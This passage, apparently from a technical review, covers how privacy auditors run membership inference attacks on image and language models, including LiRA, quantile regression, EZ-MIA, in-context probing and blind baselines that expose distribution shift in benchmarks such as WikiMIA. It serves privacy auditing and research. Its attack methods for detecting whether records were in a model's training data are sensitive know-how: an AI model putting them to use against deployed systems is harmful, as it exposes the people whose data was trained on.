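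A test set can still be too small, as the clinic's 200 patients would be. Some developers also train the final version on all their data, including the test set, once they have chosen its settings. If developers use the test set only to choose between versions, the chosen version may do unusually well on those records. This makes the records look a little more like members, which raises the measured false positive rate, so the bound is still valid but smaller than it could be.

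A more serious problem is that a test set may not be a random sample from the same source as the training data. One of the test sets in iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, is nominally matched to the training data because it comes from the same camera locations. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell the training photographs from these test photographs without using any target model. The best reached an AUC of 0.847. The two sets differed in which animals appeared and how far the animals were from the camera, among other things. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the audit sample's effective size was only 14% of its nominal size.

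An attack could exploit the same differences and appear to detect membership. A difference between members and non-members that is visible in the records themselves is called a distribution shift. It can make a lower bound on ε false, as in the earlier example of patients from another hospital.

iWildCam also shows how a test set can hide leakage. The cameras take bursts of pictures, so many photographs are near-duplicates of the frames before and after them. If someone picks test photographs at random from the whole collection, there is no distribution shift, but a test photograph of a deer may be almost identical to a training photograph taken a second earlier. A model that memorised the training frame will also do well on the test frame. The test then flags both, and the audit finds little or no leakage. Cebere and colleagues add that a developer who knows which records an auditor will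 use could exploit this deliberately, by training on those records or close copies of them.

Hospital data have the same structure, since one patient may have five stays. A random split by stay puts some of a patient's stays in training and others in the test set, so the hospital should split by patient.

### Why substitutes mislead

An auditor who has no test set can instead collect similar records that the model can't have seen, which for a language model usually means text written after its training cutoff. Researchers adopted this approach in 2023. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Attacks seemed to work well on such benchmarks. The first one tested on WikiMIA reached an AUC of 0.74 against a 30-billion-parameter model, and the same method reached 0.88 against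 GPT-3 on a similar set of books.

The results were very different on a proper split. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text with its own test set, so the researchers could take members from the training set and non-members from the test set. Across models with up to 12 billion parameters and seven kinds of text, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 except on GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, the best attack on the largest model reached 0.558. Duan and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks had probably succeeded because the members and non-members came from different periods.

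The gap also exists partly because the five attacks were weaker than the ones Hayes and colleagues later ran. But that can't explain why the same kind of method did so much better on WikiMIA.

Two papers released within a week of each other in June 2024 settled the question by guessing membership without using the model. In one of them, *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used only the records themselves. Their simplest rule for WikiMIA was to guess "member" if the latest date in a passage was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack, which did query a model, had caught 43.2%. A classifier that only counted words caught 94.7%. On all eight benchmarks they examined, a blind method beat the best reported attack.

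For an audit, the consequence is worse than an unfair comparison between attacks. The usual formula converts a TPR of 94.7% at an FPR of 5% into an ε of at least 2.9. The word counter would therefore appear to show a substantial leak from any model, even one that ignores its training data.

Meeus and colleagues ran a similar word-counting classifier on six collections of substitute data and found a distribution shift in all of them. They counted at least ten attacks that researchers had evaluated on such data. When they retested several of these on random splits of the Pile, the attacks did little better than guessing.

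Members and non-members can be easy to tell apart even after careful matching. One earlier dataset, by some of the same researchers, used books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and matched members and non-members by original publication year. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89.

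They then narrowed the time gap, comparing scientific papers from the last month of a model's training data with papers from the month after. This lowered the classifier's AUC to 0.534. But Das and colleagues found that checking for a few telltale words still identified 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the best attack. The later papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a label used in submissions to a computer-vision conference whose deadline had just passed.

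Even a genuine test set can stop being a random sample if someone filters it. Duan and colleagues found that much of the text in the Pile's test set also appears in its training set. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia passage also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in a GitHub passage. It is hard to say what "non-member" means for a passage when most of its phrases appear in the training data. So they also tried keeping only the test passages with little overlap, and the attacks performed better.

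But Meeus and colleagues showed that this filtering brings back the distribution shift. Their blind classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 on the unfiltered random splits. After strict filtering, it was 0.73 for scientific papers, 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub, because the remaining non-members were unusual passages. Even mild filtering gave an AUC of 0.68 for GitHub. Most of the attacks in Duan and colleagues' tests had scored about the same on GitHub, so their one apparent success may also have come from a distribution shift.

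A blind classifier is an easy check, and an auditor with substitute non-members should run one first. If it beats guessing, a naive bound is unsafe. If it doesn't, a better classifier might still find a difference, so a score near 0.5 can't prove that the two sets match. If a blind classifier beats every attack, that shows only that these records can't be used to determine whether the model is private.

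*Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much substitute non-members can distort a privacy bound, using image models trained on CIFAR-10. With properly matched non-members, the lower bound on μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, was 0.76. It rose to 1.51 when the non-members were images with strongly altered brightness, and to 2.00 when they came from CINIC-10, a similar collection that draws mostly on another source. These increases came from the choice of non-members rather than from leakage.

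An auditor can try to correct for the shift, but no correction helps when the two groups barely overlap. Cebere and colleagues considered comparing the Enron emails, company messages in the Pile, with emails from a public spam collection. Blind classifiers told them apart with an AUC of about 0.98. An uncorrected audit would have shown a large leak, but the corrected lower bound was zero.

### An audit with no reference models that still needs a control group

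Some methods avoid reference models but still need held-out data. One example is an audit for synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. A hospital might release these to researchers instead of its patients' records. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) audits such a release without reference models, canaries or any access to the model that produced it. The method needs only the synthetic records, the real records behind them and a control group of real records that the generator never used.

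The hospital first randomly selects the patients whose data will be used to generate the synthetic records, and the rest become the control group. The auditor then lists details that are rare among all the patients, such as a phone number that belongs to only one of them, and looks for them in the synthetic records. A match with a control patient can't be a leak from the hospital's training data, and Amin and colleagues call it a phantom disclosure. It can happen because the generator has learned the local area code and produces a real number by chance, or because it uses a public language model that was trained on web text containing the number.

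Phantoms were common. In one financial dataset, they made up 271 of the 763 matches with identifying details, so counting every match as a leak would have badly overstated the risk.

The control group also makes a lower bound on ε possible. If the generator learned nothing about individuals, and half the patients were used for training, about half of the matches should belong to training patients. A larger share is evidence of leakage. Let p be the probability that a patient was used for training, and let A be the share of matches that belong to training patients, minus an allowance for chance. Then

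ε ≥ ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(A/(1 − A)).

Suppose 100 phone numbers, each from a different patient, appear in the synthetic records, and 80 of them belong to training patients. With p = 1/2, the first term is zero. At 95% confidence, the allowance is √(ln(20)/200), or 0.12, so A is 0.68 and ε is at least 0.74. Without a control group, the auditor would see 80 matches but couldn't tell how many to expect by chance.

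Amin and colleagues withheld about half of the records in their experiments. They note that an existing validation set could serve as the control group. Their method allows uneven splits, but a smaller control group weakens the evidence. If the hospital used 90% of its patients for training, about 90 of the 100 matches would belong to training patients by chance alone. Even if all 100 belonged to training patients, the formula above would give no positive bound. An exact binomial calculation would give a bound of only 1.3, compared with 3.5 for an even split.

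The method searches for matching details instead of using reference models, which can require days or years of computing. But a hospital that has already generated synthetic records from all its patients can't use it, because no patients are left for the control group.

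## Calibrating membership scores without training reference models

A single loss threshold is the membership test that needs the least compute, but it misclassifies easy non-members as members and hard members, such as the infection patient, as non-members. Reference models correct for this by estimating how each record would have scored had it not been in the training data. Without them, a method needs another way to estimate that score.

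### Quantile regression

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives each record its own threshold. The auditor collects non-members and computes the target model's score on each, then trains one extra model, a regressor, on these scores. The regressor uses a record's features to predict the score that only a fraction α of similar non-members would exceed. This prediction is the record's threshold, and the test flags the record as a member if its score is higher.

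Suppose the auditor has ten held-out hernia patients and ten held-out infection patients, and α is 10%. On the stretched scale that LiRA uses, the target's scores for them are:

| Held-out patients | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Hernia | 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 5.0 |
| Infection | −0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.6 |

A single threshold that flags two of the 20 must lie between 4.2 and 4.4. Separate thresholds would lie between 4.4 and 5.0 for hernias and between 1.9 and 2.6 for infections. The two patients from the LiRA example both scored 3.5, so the single threshold flags neither, while the separate thresholds flag the infection patient but not the hernia patient.

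Real patients don't fall into two tidy groups, so the regressor has to learn how the threshold varies with age, diagnosis and so on. It does this by minimising the pinball loss, which for a threshold q and an observed score s is

PB(q, s) = max{α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q)}.

With α = 10%, the loss is 0.1 for every unit by which the threshold exceeds a score and 0.9 for every unit by which it falls short. For the infection patients, a threshold of 1.0 has five scores below it and five above. Raising it slightly increases the loss from the scores below by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per unit and reduces the loss from the scores above by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the threshold should go up. Once nine scores lie below it and one above, the increase of 9 × 0.1 equals the decrease of 1 × 0.9, so any threshold between the ninth and tenth scores minimizes the loss.

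Bertran and colleagues prove that minimising this loss over the whole population gives an FPR of exactly α, provided the regressor can shift all its thresholds by a constant. If it can also shift the thresholds of a particular group, the FPR is α within that group too. The single threshold above does not achieve this, since it flags 20% of hernia patients and no infection patients. A regressor fitted to a finite sample may miss the ideal thresholds, so the auditor should still count false alarms on fresh non-members. Bertran and colleagues did this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

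Quantile regression calibrates a patient's score using other patients' scores on the target model, rather than the same patient's scores on other models, as LiRA does. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know how the developer built the target, and there are no reference models that could fail to match it. Fitting the regressor took about half an hour on one GPU for the small CIFAR images and 16 hours for ImageNet. Including the search for good settings, the totals were 4 hours for CIFAR and 128 for ImageNet.

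Bertran and colleagues report precision for equal numbers of members and non-members, which converts directly into the true positive rate (TPR). These are the converted rates at an FPR of 1%:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| LiRA with eight reference models | 4.9% | 24% | 17% |
| Quantile regression | 1.7% | 3.9% | 38% |

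Quantile regression clearly outperformed LiRA on ImageNet and clearly underperformed it on the other two datasets. The ImageNet result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because LiRA was still improving as the researchers added reference models, identifying 8% of members with four, 15% with six and 17% with eight. They couldn't run 64, so they took that curve from the original LiRA paper, whose results were weaker than those of their own replication. On eight tasks with tabular data, the kind a hospital would have, quantile regression was more precise than LiRA with 64 reference models on four and less precise on the other four.

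In all these experiments, the method whose thresholds had the lowest pinball loss on non-members was also the best attack. An auditor can therefore use this loss to compare candidate attacks without knowing any members.

Quantile regression needs less computing than training reference models, but more held-out data. Bertran and colleagues fitted each image regressor on the half of the training images that they had withheld from the target. LiRA's reference models can train on the target's own members, but the regressor can't, because it would learn to treat the members' raised scores as normal. The auditor also needs additional non-members to measure the FPR. For their audits in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) set aside 10,000 to 20,000 images just to fit the regressor.

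Bertran and colleagues suspect that the 25,000 images available for fitting on CIFAR were too few, and they point out that reference models are practical to train for datasets of that size. The dementia clinic with 2,000 patients should probably train reference models. Quantile regression is better suited to a huge model with plentiful held-out records. If the developer trained on only a small fraction of a large population, the auditor can draw a fresh sample from that population and treat it as non-members.

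### Held-out data with whole classes missing

Sometimes an auditor can't obtain the records that matter. For *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) consulted practitioners who want to check whether image models were trained on child sexual abuse material. The law bars most auditors from collecting such images, so they have no examples of that class. The hospital's auditor would be in a similar position if no infection patients had been held out.

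Reference models work poorly when the attacker's data is missing a class. A classifier that has never seen a class gives it a probability of almost zero, so any probability the target gives it looks like memorisation, for members and non-members alike. Thaker and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, by removing each class in turn from the attacker's data. At a false positive rate of 1%, offline LiRA with 16 reference models identified an average of 1.4% of the missing class's members, about as many as a single loss threshold. Quantile regression identified 3.8%. RMIA, which also compares the target with reference models, often did worse than LiRA.

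The advantage was small on CINIC-10, but on Texas hospital records with 10 of 100 procedures missing, quantile regression caught up to twice as many members as RMIA. On ImageNet, it caught about 3.8% of members from the missing classes whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 classes were missing. With all classes available, it caught 9.0% of members overall. The regressor seems to learn signs of difficulty that classes share.

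Better detection doesn't give the auditor a known FPR. Thaker and colleagues measured theirs on non-members from the missing class, which the auditor in their scenario would not have. That auditor would have to rely on their theorem, under which a regressor fitted to the available classes has the right FPR on the full population if the density ratio between the two populations is a linear function of the features the regressor has learned. Roughly, this means that some reweighting of the available records must make them resemble the full population. No reweighting can do this if infection patients look like nobody in the sample, and the auditor would need records from some infection patients to check the condition.

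Yang and colleagues studied a milder problem, in which the substitute non-members come from a different source but cover the same classes. Properly matched non-members sometimes scored higher than the substitutes' scores suggested. A threshold fitted to such substitutes would then push the false-positive rate above α.

### Comparing a record with its neighbours

An auditor can also calibrate a record's score against the scores of a few records that closely resemble it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) makes one change to offline LiRA, replacing the record's scores on reference models with its neighbours' scores on the target model. Suppose a dozen similar infection patients outside the training data have a mean score of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The tested patient's score of 3.5 is then 2.5 standard deviations above the mean,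 which gives a membership score of 0.994, the same as with reference models.

Calibrating a record's score against its neighbours' scores works only if the target model's score changes smoothly between similar records and the neighbours are at the right distance. A very different patient's record is a poor baseline, while a near-copy of a memorised record also gets a raised score, which hides the leak. The right distance varies from record to record, and Rita and colleagues found no rule for setting it in advance.

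They worked with images. As neighbours, they used either the most similar test-set photographs of the same class or versions of each photograph that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had redrawn with substantial changes. They also scored the neighbours on a snapshot of the target from early in training, before it had memorised much. Developers can save such snapshots without extra training, but outsiders rarely have them.

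The researchers gave 500 images per dataset wrong labels and included each in the training data of half of the 64 target models. The table shows how many members each score identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The neighbour method here uses generated images and early snapshots, and the baseline is the loss-based score from an earlier one-run audit.

| Target models | Baseline | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
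|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no protection | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CINIC-10, no protection | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, differentially private training | 0.65% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

On unprotected models, the neighbour method provides most of the benefit of reference models. The test conditions were favourable, though, because they used mislabeled images, which leak more than ordinary ones. The researchers also tried 36 combinations of generator settings and reported the best, and they chose the snapshot that showed the most leakage. Both choices require knowing some of the members. With differentially private training, the neighbour method identified only a fifth as many members as LiRA. Its average lower bound on ε was 1.78, compared with 1.29 for the baseline and 2.99 for LiRA.

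### Scores that use only the text

For language models, researchers have tried to judge a passage's difficulty from the passage itself. One score divides the loss by the passage's size after compression with the program zlib, because repetitive text is easy to compress and predict. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unfamiliar passage will contain a few very surprising words. Min-K%++ first standardises each token's log-probability against those of the other tokens the model could have predicted at that position. The neighbourhood attack compares the passage's loss with the losses of about 100 slightly altered versions.

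These scores take little compute but are weak. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared several of them on nine combinations of model and dataset in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. The zlib score's AUC was always within 0.01 of the plain loss's, and Min-K%++ was worse than the plain loss all nine times. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) found that the neighbourhood attack was also worse than the plain loss on all nine combinations they tested. Min-K% did better on medical conversations, raising the AUC from 0.770 to 0.837 on one model. A passage's compressibility or rarest words apparently give only a rough estimate of how well the model would have predicted it without training on it.

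### Borrowing the model from before fine-tuning

Many organisations fine-tune a published language model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own. If that collection is private, the published version, or checkpoint, was never trained on it. An auditor can run both models on a record and see what fine-tuning changed.

Ilić and colleagues calibrate membership scores without training reference models, using an attack called EZ-MIA. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. At each one, it takes the log-probability of the correct token under the fine-tuned model and subtracts the log-probability under the checkpoint the model was fine-tuned from. The membership score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases.

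Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned a model on discharge notes, and the model mispredicts three tokens in one note. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the first correct token from 1% to 10% and the second from 5% to 10%, but lowered the third from 20% to 10%. The changes in log-probability are 2.30, 0.69 and −0.69, so the score is 2.99/0.69, or about 4.3. For a note outside the training data, the increases and decreases would tend to be closer to equal.

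The wrong guesses are informative because a training step raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase is 19 times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95, and only members receive it directly. On one GPT-2 model, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the ranking at 69% of the wrongly guessed positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the model guessed correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%.

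For their headline result, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 for three epochs on 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, then tested EZ-MIA on these and 10,000 other passages. At an FPR of 0.1%, EZ-MIA identified 14.0% of members, compared with 1.8% for SPV-MIA, the previous best attack. SPV-MIA fine-tunes a reference model on text generated by the target and runs models about 42 times per passage, while EZ-MIA runs them twice. Ignoring sampling error, the lower bound ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR) would rise from 2.9 with SPV-MIA to 4.9 with EZ-MIA.

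Results depend heavily on how the developer fine-tuned the model. LoRA, a popular method, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On news articles, EZ-MIA caught 82.6% of members at an FPR of 1% after full fine-tuning of GPT-2, but only 1.5% after LoRA. For the larger Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, it caught 99.0% after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA. On Enron emails, EZ-MIA had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.89 across four models, but it never caught more than 3.4% of members at an FPR of 1%.

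### Measuring how much a model could still learn

Lu and colleagues calibrate membership scores using only the target model. Because training has diminishing returns, further training after fine-tuning can improve the model only a little on members but more on non-members. They checked this by fine-tuning a model on medical conversations and then training it briefly on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members together. The average loss fell by 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members.

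An outsider usually can't train the target further, so the attack imitates a training step with a prompt. It places a related example before the record and measures how much more likely the correct answer becomes. A large improvement suggests that the record wasn't in the training data. The attack tries several examples and keeps the largest improvement. They can be similar public records or variants of the record itself, such as a copy with about half its words masked or an alternative answer from another language model. Prompting only roughly imitates training. Its improvements had a correlation of 0.55 with those from a real training step, and the correlation fell sharply when the examples were unrelated to the record.

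Lu and colleagues compared the self-variant version with other attacks on a fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Attack | What it uses besides the target | News summaries | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | Nothing | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Min-K% | Nothing | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| In-context probing | Variants of the record | 51.8% | 17.2% |
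| Loss compared with the checkpoint | The checkpoint | 35.4% | 1.8% |
| SPV-MIA | A reference model fine-tuned on held-out records | 60.2% | 3.4% |

So in-context probing can compete with attacks that have a reference model, but it needs a target that makes good use of examples in its prompt. On Pythia, an older model without instruction training, it caught 14.4% of members on the news summaries, while SPV-MIA caught 53.1%. On Llama, replacing the variants with examples from a general public dataset cut the share caught on the news summaries from 51.8% to 2.0%.

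### A reference model that someone else paid for

EZ-MIA trains nothing, but it still uses a reference model, a checkpoint that someone else trained. When Ilić and colleagues replaced the matching checkpoint with a smaller model in a preliminary test, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.789. With an untrained network, it fell to 0.591.

In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) measured how much the checkpoint helps on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order. Their attack had average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 with the checkpoint, while the version they designed for auditors without one had 0.61 and 0.64. When they used the checkpoint only to choose which words to test, and not in the scoring, the AUCs were 0.56 and 0.62. The checkpoint therefore matters because it gives the attack something to compare the target's probabilities with.

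An auditor has a checkpoint only if the target is a fine-tuned model of known origin. Jun and No give two cases: a published base model has a disclosed derivative, or a developer has kept both versions. Neither applies to someone testing a commercial chatbot of undisclosed origin.

Even the right checkpoint is an imperfect reference. It was trained on none of the fine-tuning data, whereas a proper reference model would lack only the record under test. A model that the hospital fine-tunes on discharge notes will predict all discharge notes better than the checkpoint does, including notes that weren't in its training data. Lu and colleagues replaced the checkpoint with a reference model fine-tuned on held-out records from the same source. This raised the AUC in all nine of their comparisons, for example from 0.796 to 0.870 on medical conversations, though the results at an FPR of 1% were mixed.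 It also required an extra training run and held-out data, both of which using the checkpoint avoids.

Ilić and colleagues write that their attack, EZ-MIA, requires no samples from the target's training distribution. This is true of computing the score, but choosing a threshold with a known FPR requires non-members, and they had 10,000. Jun and No had 1,000 for each kind of text, and they warn that an FPR of 0.1% then depends on roughly one false alarm. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on all its discharge notes could use EZ-MIA to rank its patients by apparent exposure, but it couldn't derive a valid lower bound on ε because it would have no non-members left.

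### Why success on fine-tuned models does not carry over to pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, and it usually uses text from the web. Ilić and colleagues say that applying their attack to pretraining remains an open problem.

The membership signal is much fainter for pretraining data than for fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning collections are small, so each record has a large influence on the model, even in a single pass. EZ-MIA reached an AUC of 0.895 after one pass over a set of news articles and 0.957 after three. For another model, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 250,000 text passages lowered the AUC from 0.870 to 0.724. Pretraining collections are far larger still, and even with LiRA, Hayes and colleagues found only a faint signal in models they pretrained under normal conditions.

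Pretraining also has no useful earlier checkpoint because it starts from random parameters, and an untrained network barely worked as a reference even for a fine-tuned model. Another company's model is a doubtful substitute because it may have trained on many of the same web pages, in which case it can't show how a model behaves that hasn't seen them.

In-context probing doesn't need a checkpoint, but it probably can't detect pretraining data either. Lu and colleagues replaced some of their non-members with Wikipedia passages from Pythia's pretraining data to see whether the attack would mistake them for fine-tuning members. The attack did only slightly worse, so pretraining text scored much like text the model had never seen. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuning records were medical conversations.

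A developer might do better with snapshots saved during pretraining. A snapshot from halfway through a single pass over the data has not been trained on the second half of the texts, so it could serve as a reference model for those texts. Rita and colleagues used early snapshots only with small image models and left language models to future work.

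## Estimating vulnerability from one model's own losses

A developer may want to know how many patients a strong attack would expose without needing to know which ones. LiRA can answer this, but it requires training dozens of reference models. Some recent methods instead predict LiRA's result from numbers the developer already has, such as the target model's losses on its training and test records. Researchers run LiRA on other models, look for a statistic that takes little compute and correlates with LiRA's success, and then compute that statistic for a new model.

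A model-level score estimates the share of members that LiRA would identify, which helps a hospital choose between versions of a model. A record-level ranking lists patients from most to least exposed. It helps the hospital decide whom to protect, but doesn't show how many patients are in danger. A model can have a good model-level score even if a patient is badly exposed. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Aerni and colleagues in which the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% was 4% on average but reached 99.9% for individual records.

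### The missing tail

The model-level estimator of Dodd and colleagues starts from the distribution of losses. Most records have low losses whether or not they are members, and a minority form a long tail of high losses. In image classifiers, that tail consists mostly of non-members. Members and non-members come from the same source, so if training had no effect on individual records, the same share of each group would be in the tail. Training must therefore have lowered the losses of the members that would otherwise be there.

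Suppose the hospital trained its model on 10,000 patients, the members, and held out 2,000. Only 10 members, or 0.1%, have a loss above 2.5, compared with 300 held-out patients, or 15%. If the hospital had left the members out of training, about 1,500 of them would have had losses above 2.5. Training therefore lowered the losses of about 1,490 patients below 2.5. Their losses alone don't identify them, because a memorised infection patient now has a loss similar to that of an easy hernia patient. But LiRA is good at identifying these patients, since reference models trained without them give them high losses and the target model doesn't.

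The 15% is the true negative rate (TNR) of the loss attack, meaning the share of non-members that a loss threshold correctly labels "non-member". The threshold is the loss that only a fraction β of members exceed. If m is the share of members that training moved below the threshold, and training pushed none above it, then

TNR = m + β.

If LiRA catches a fraction κ (kappa) of the members that moved, and hardly any others, then

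TPR ≈ κ · (TNR − β).

Dodd and colleagues set β equal to the FPR at which they want to predict LiRA's TPR, usually 0.1%. The equation for the TNR follows from simple counting and holds for any shape of loss distribution. The equation for the TPR is useful only if κ is similar across models. No theory guarantees this, but they found it roughly true of image classifiers when LiRA always used the same number of reference models.

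### Why language models need a different statistic

The tail method fails on language models, and the formula for LiRA's score helps to explain why. Dodd and colleagues analyse Gaussian process regression, a kind of model simple enough for them to write the score down exactly. Let y be the true answer for a record. Models trained with the record predict it with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and models trained without it have mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

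ln Λ = ln(σ_out / σ_in) + [(y − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (y − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²)].

The logarithm on the right is the variance-ratio term. It is large when training on a record makes the model much more certain about that record. The part in square brackets is the mean-shift term, which depends on how far training moves the prediction towards the true answer.

Suppose a patient stayed in hospital for 12 days. Models trained without this patient predict 8 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and models trained with the patient predict 12 days on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance-ratio term is ln 4, or 1.39, and the mean-shift term is 16/8, or 2. The total is 3.39, so the true answer is about 30 times more probable under the models trained with the patient. If training on the patient had moved the average prediction from 8 days to 9 and left the standard deviation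 at 2, the variance-ratio term would be zero and the mean-shift term would be (16 − 9)/8, or about 0.9.

Image classifiers behave more like the first version of this patient's record, and the language models that Dodd and colleagues trained behave more like the second. Dodd and colleagues suggest that large text collections contain so many near-copies that a model learns little from one text that it would not have learned from the others. A text's loss is also an average over many tokens, most of which carry no sign of membership. The members' losses therefore form almost the same symmetrical hump as the non-members' losses, shifted slightly to the left.

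Without a missing tail, the TNR stays close to β and is mostly noise. The AUC of the loss attack is a better measure of a small shift because it uses every record. With 10,000 members, 10,000 non-members and a shift of half a standard deviation, estimating the shift from the TNR gives a sampling error of about 0.05, compared with 0.015 from the AUC. For image classifiers, however, the AUC also responds to small drops in loss on easy records, which have little effect on LiRA at a strict threshold.

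Dodd and colleagues choose between the two statistics by checking how closely the non-members' losses follow a bell curve with the non-members' mean and the members' standard deviation. They measure the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. They use the AUC if this gap is at most 0.5 and the TNR otherwise.

The gap was between 0.047 and 0.068 for five GPT-2 models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for 37 image classifiers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule would therefore use the AUC for at least one image classifier as well as for the GPT-2 models. Dodd and colleagues also tested 41 image models trained with RelaxLoss, a defence that makes the losses of members and non-members more alike. Over all 83 models, the rule's typical error in predicting LiRA's TPR was 0.060, compared with 0.074 for always using the TNR and 0.078 for always using the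 AUC. The 0.060 is slightly optimistic because it comes from the cut-off that minimised the error, 0.569.

### How close the predictions come

To measure the estimates' accuracy on image classifiers, Dodd and colleagues trained 37 combinations of ten architectures and four datasets, and ran LiRA with 64 reference models on each. They then fitted one straight line to predict LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from a model's TNR, and did the same for other statistics. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

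| Statistic used to predict LiRA's TPR | Reference models needed | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| TNR of the loss attack | 0 | 0.036 |
| RMIA | 2 | 0.046 |
| AUC of the loss attack | 0 | 0.068 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0 | 0.086 |

The TNR predicted LiRA's TPR to within about 3.6 percentage points, more accurately than RMIA with two reference models. It is not a better attack than RMIA, though, because it doesn't identify particular members as RMIA does. But it requires far less computation, since running the target once on its members and non-members took a median of three seconds.

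On five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the AUC of the loss attack predicted LiRA's TPR with an RMSE of 0.018. Because five models is a small sample, Dodd and colleagues also trained eight Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. LiRA required too much compute for these models, so they predicted the results of RMIA with four reference models instead. The RMSE was 0.024 for the AUC and 0.055 for the TNR, which supports their choice of the AUC but doesn't test it against LiRA again.

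For the hospital's model, the prediction takes one multiplication. Dodd and colleagues give a slope of 0.748 for LiRA with 128 reference models. With a TNR of 15%, the predicted TPR is

0.748 × 15% = 11.2%.

LiRA would identify about 1,120 of the 10,000 members at an FPR of 0.1%. For LiRA with 256 reference models, the slope is 0.875 and the prediction rises to 13.1% of members.

### How far to trust the estimate

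Those slopes are extrapolations. Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA with 8, 16, 32 and 64 reference models, found that the slope kept rising, and extended the trend with a logarithmic curve. Each doubling of the number of reference models adds about 0.127 to the slope on that curve, so the slope for 512 would be just over 1. LiRA would then identify more members than training had moved out of the tail, which contradicts the theory behind the method. The slope must therefore level off at some point, possibly before 128 reference models.

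The slope also changes with the kind of data. When Dodd and colleagues left out each architecture in turn and predicted its results from the others, the RMSE rose only to 0.038, but it rose to 0.064 when they left out a whole dataset. It was 0.098 when they applied the line from the image models to text and tabular tasks, including one with Texas hospital stays. The hospital's discharge model belongs with these tasks, so its prediction of 11.2% could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. The line tended to overestimate the risk on these tasks, which is the safer direction for an audit.

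Dodd and colleagues recommend refitting the slope for each family of tasks. The hospital would have to run LiRA on a few of its own models first, but could reuse the slope for later versions. It may not need the slope to compare versions, because TNR and LiRA's TPR ranked architectures similarly within each image dataset (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.95). The hospital could rank its 20 candidate models by TNR and run LiRA only on the finalists.

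The estimate is less useful for showing that a model leaks little. An error of 3.6 percentage points hardly matters if LiRA would catch 30% of members, but it is larger than the catch rate itself if LiRA would catch 1%.

LiRA's own results may also be too high. Jälkö and colleagues point out that the usual LiRA experiment, which Dodd and colleagues follow, trains models on overlapping halves of one pool, so the models differ less than they would if each had fresh data from the wider population. The variance from sampling the data is only about half what it should be, which makes LiRA's "with" and "without" curves too narrow and too easy to tell apart. Their simplest correction would lower an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.64, although it can overshoot because some of the variation comes from randomness in training. If LiRA's results are inflated, predictions from a slope fitted to them will also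 be too high.

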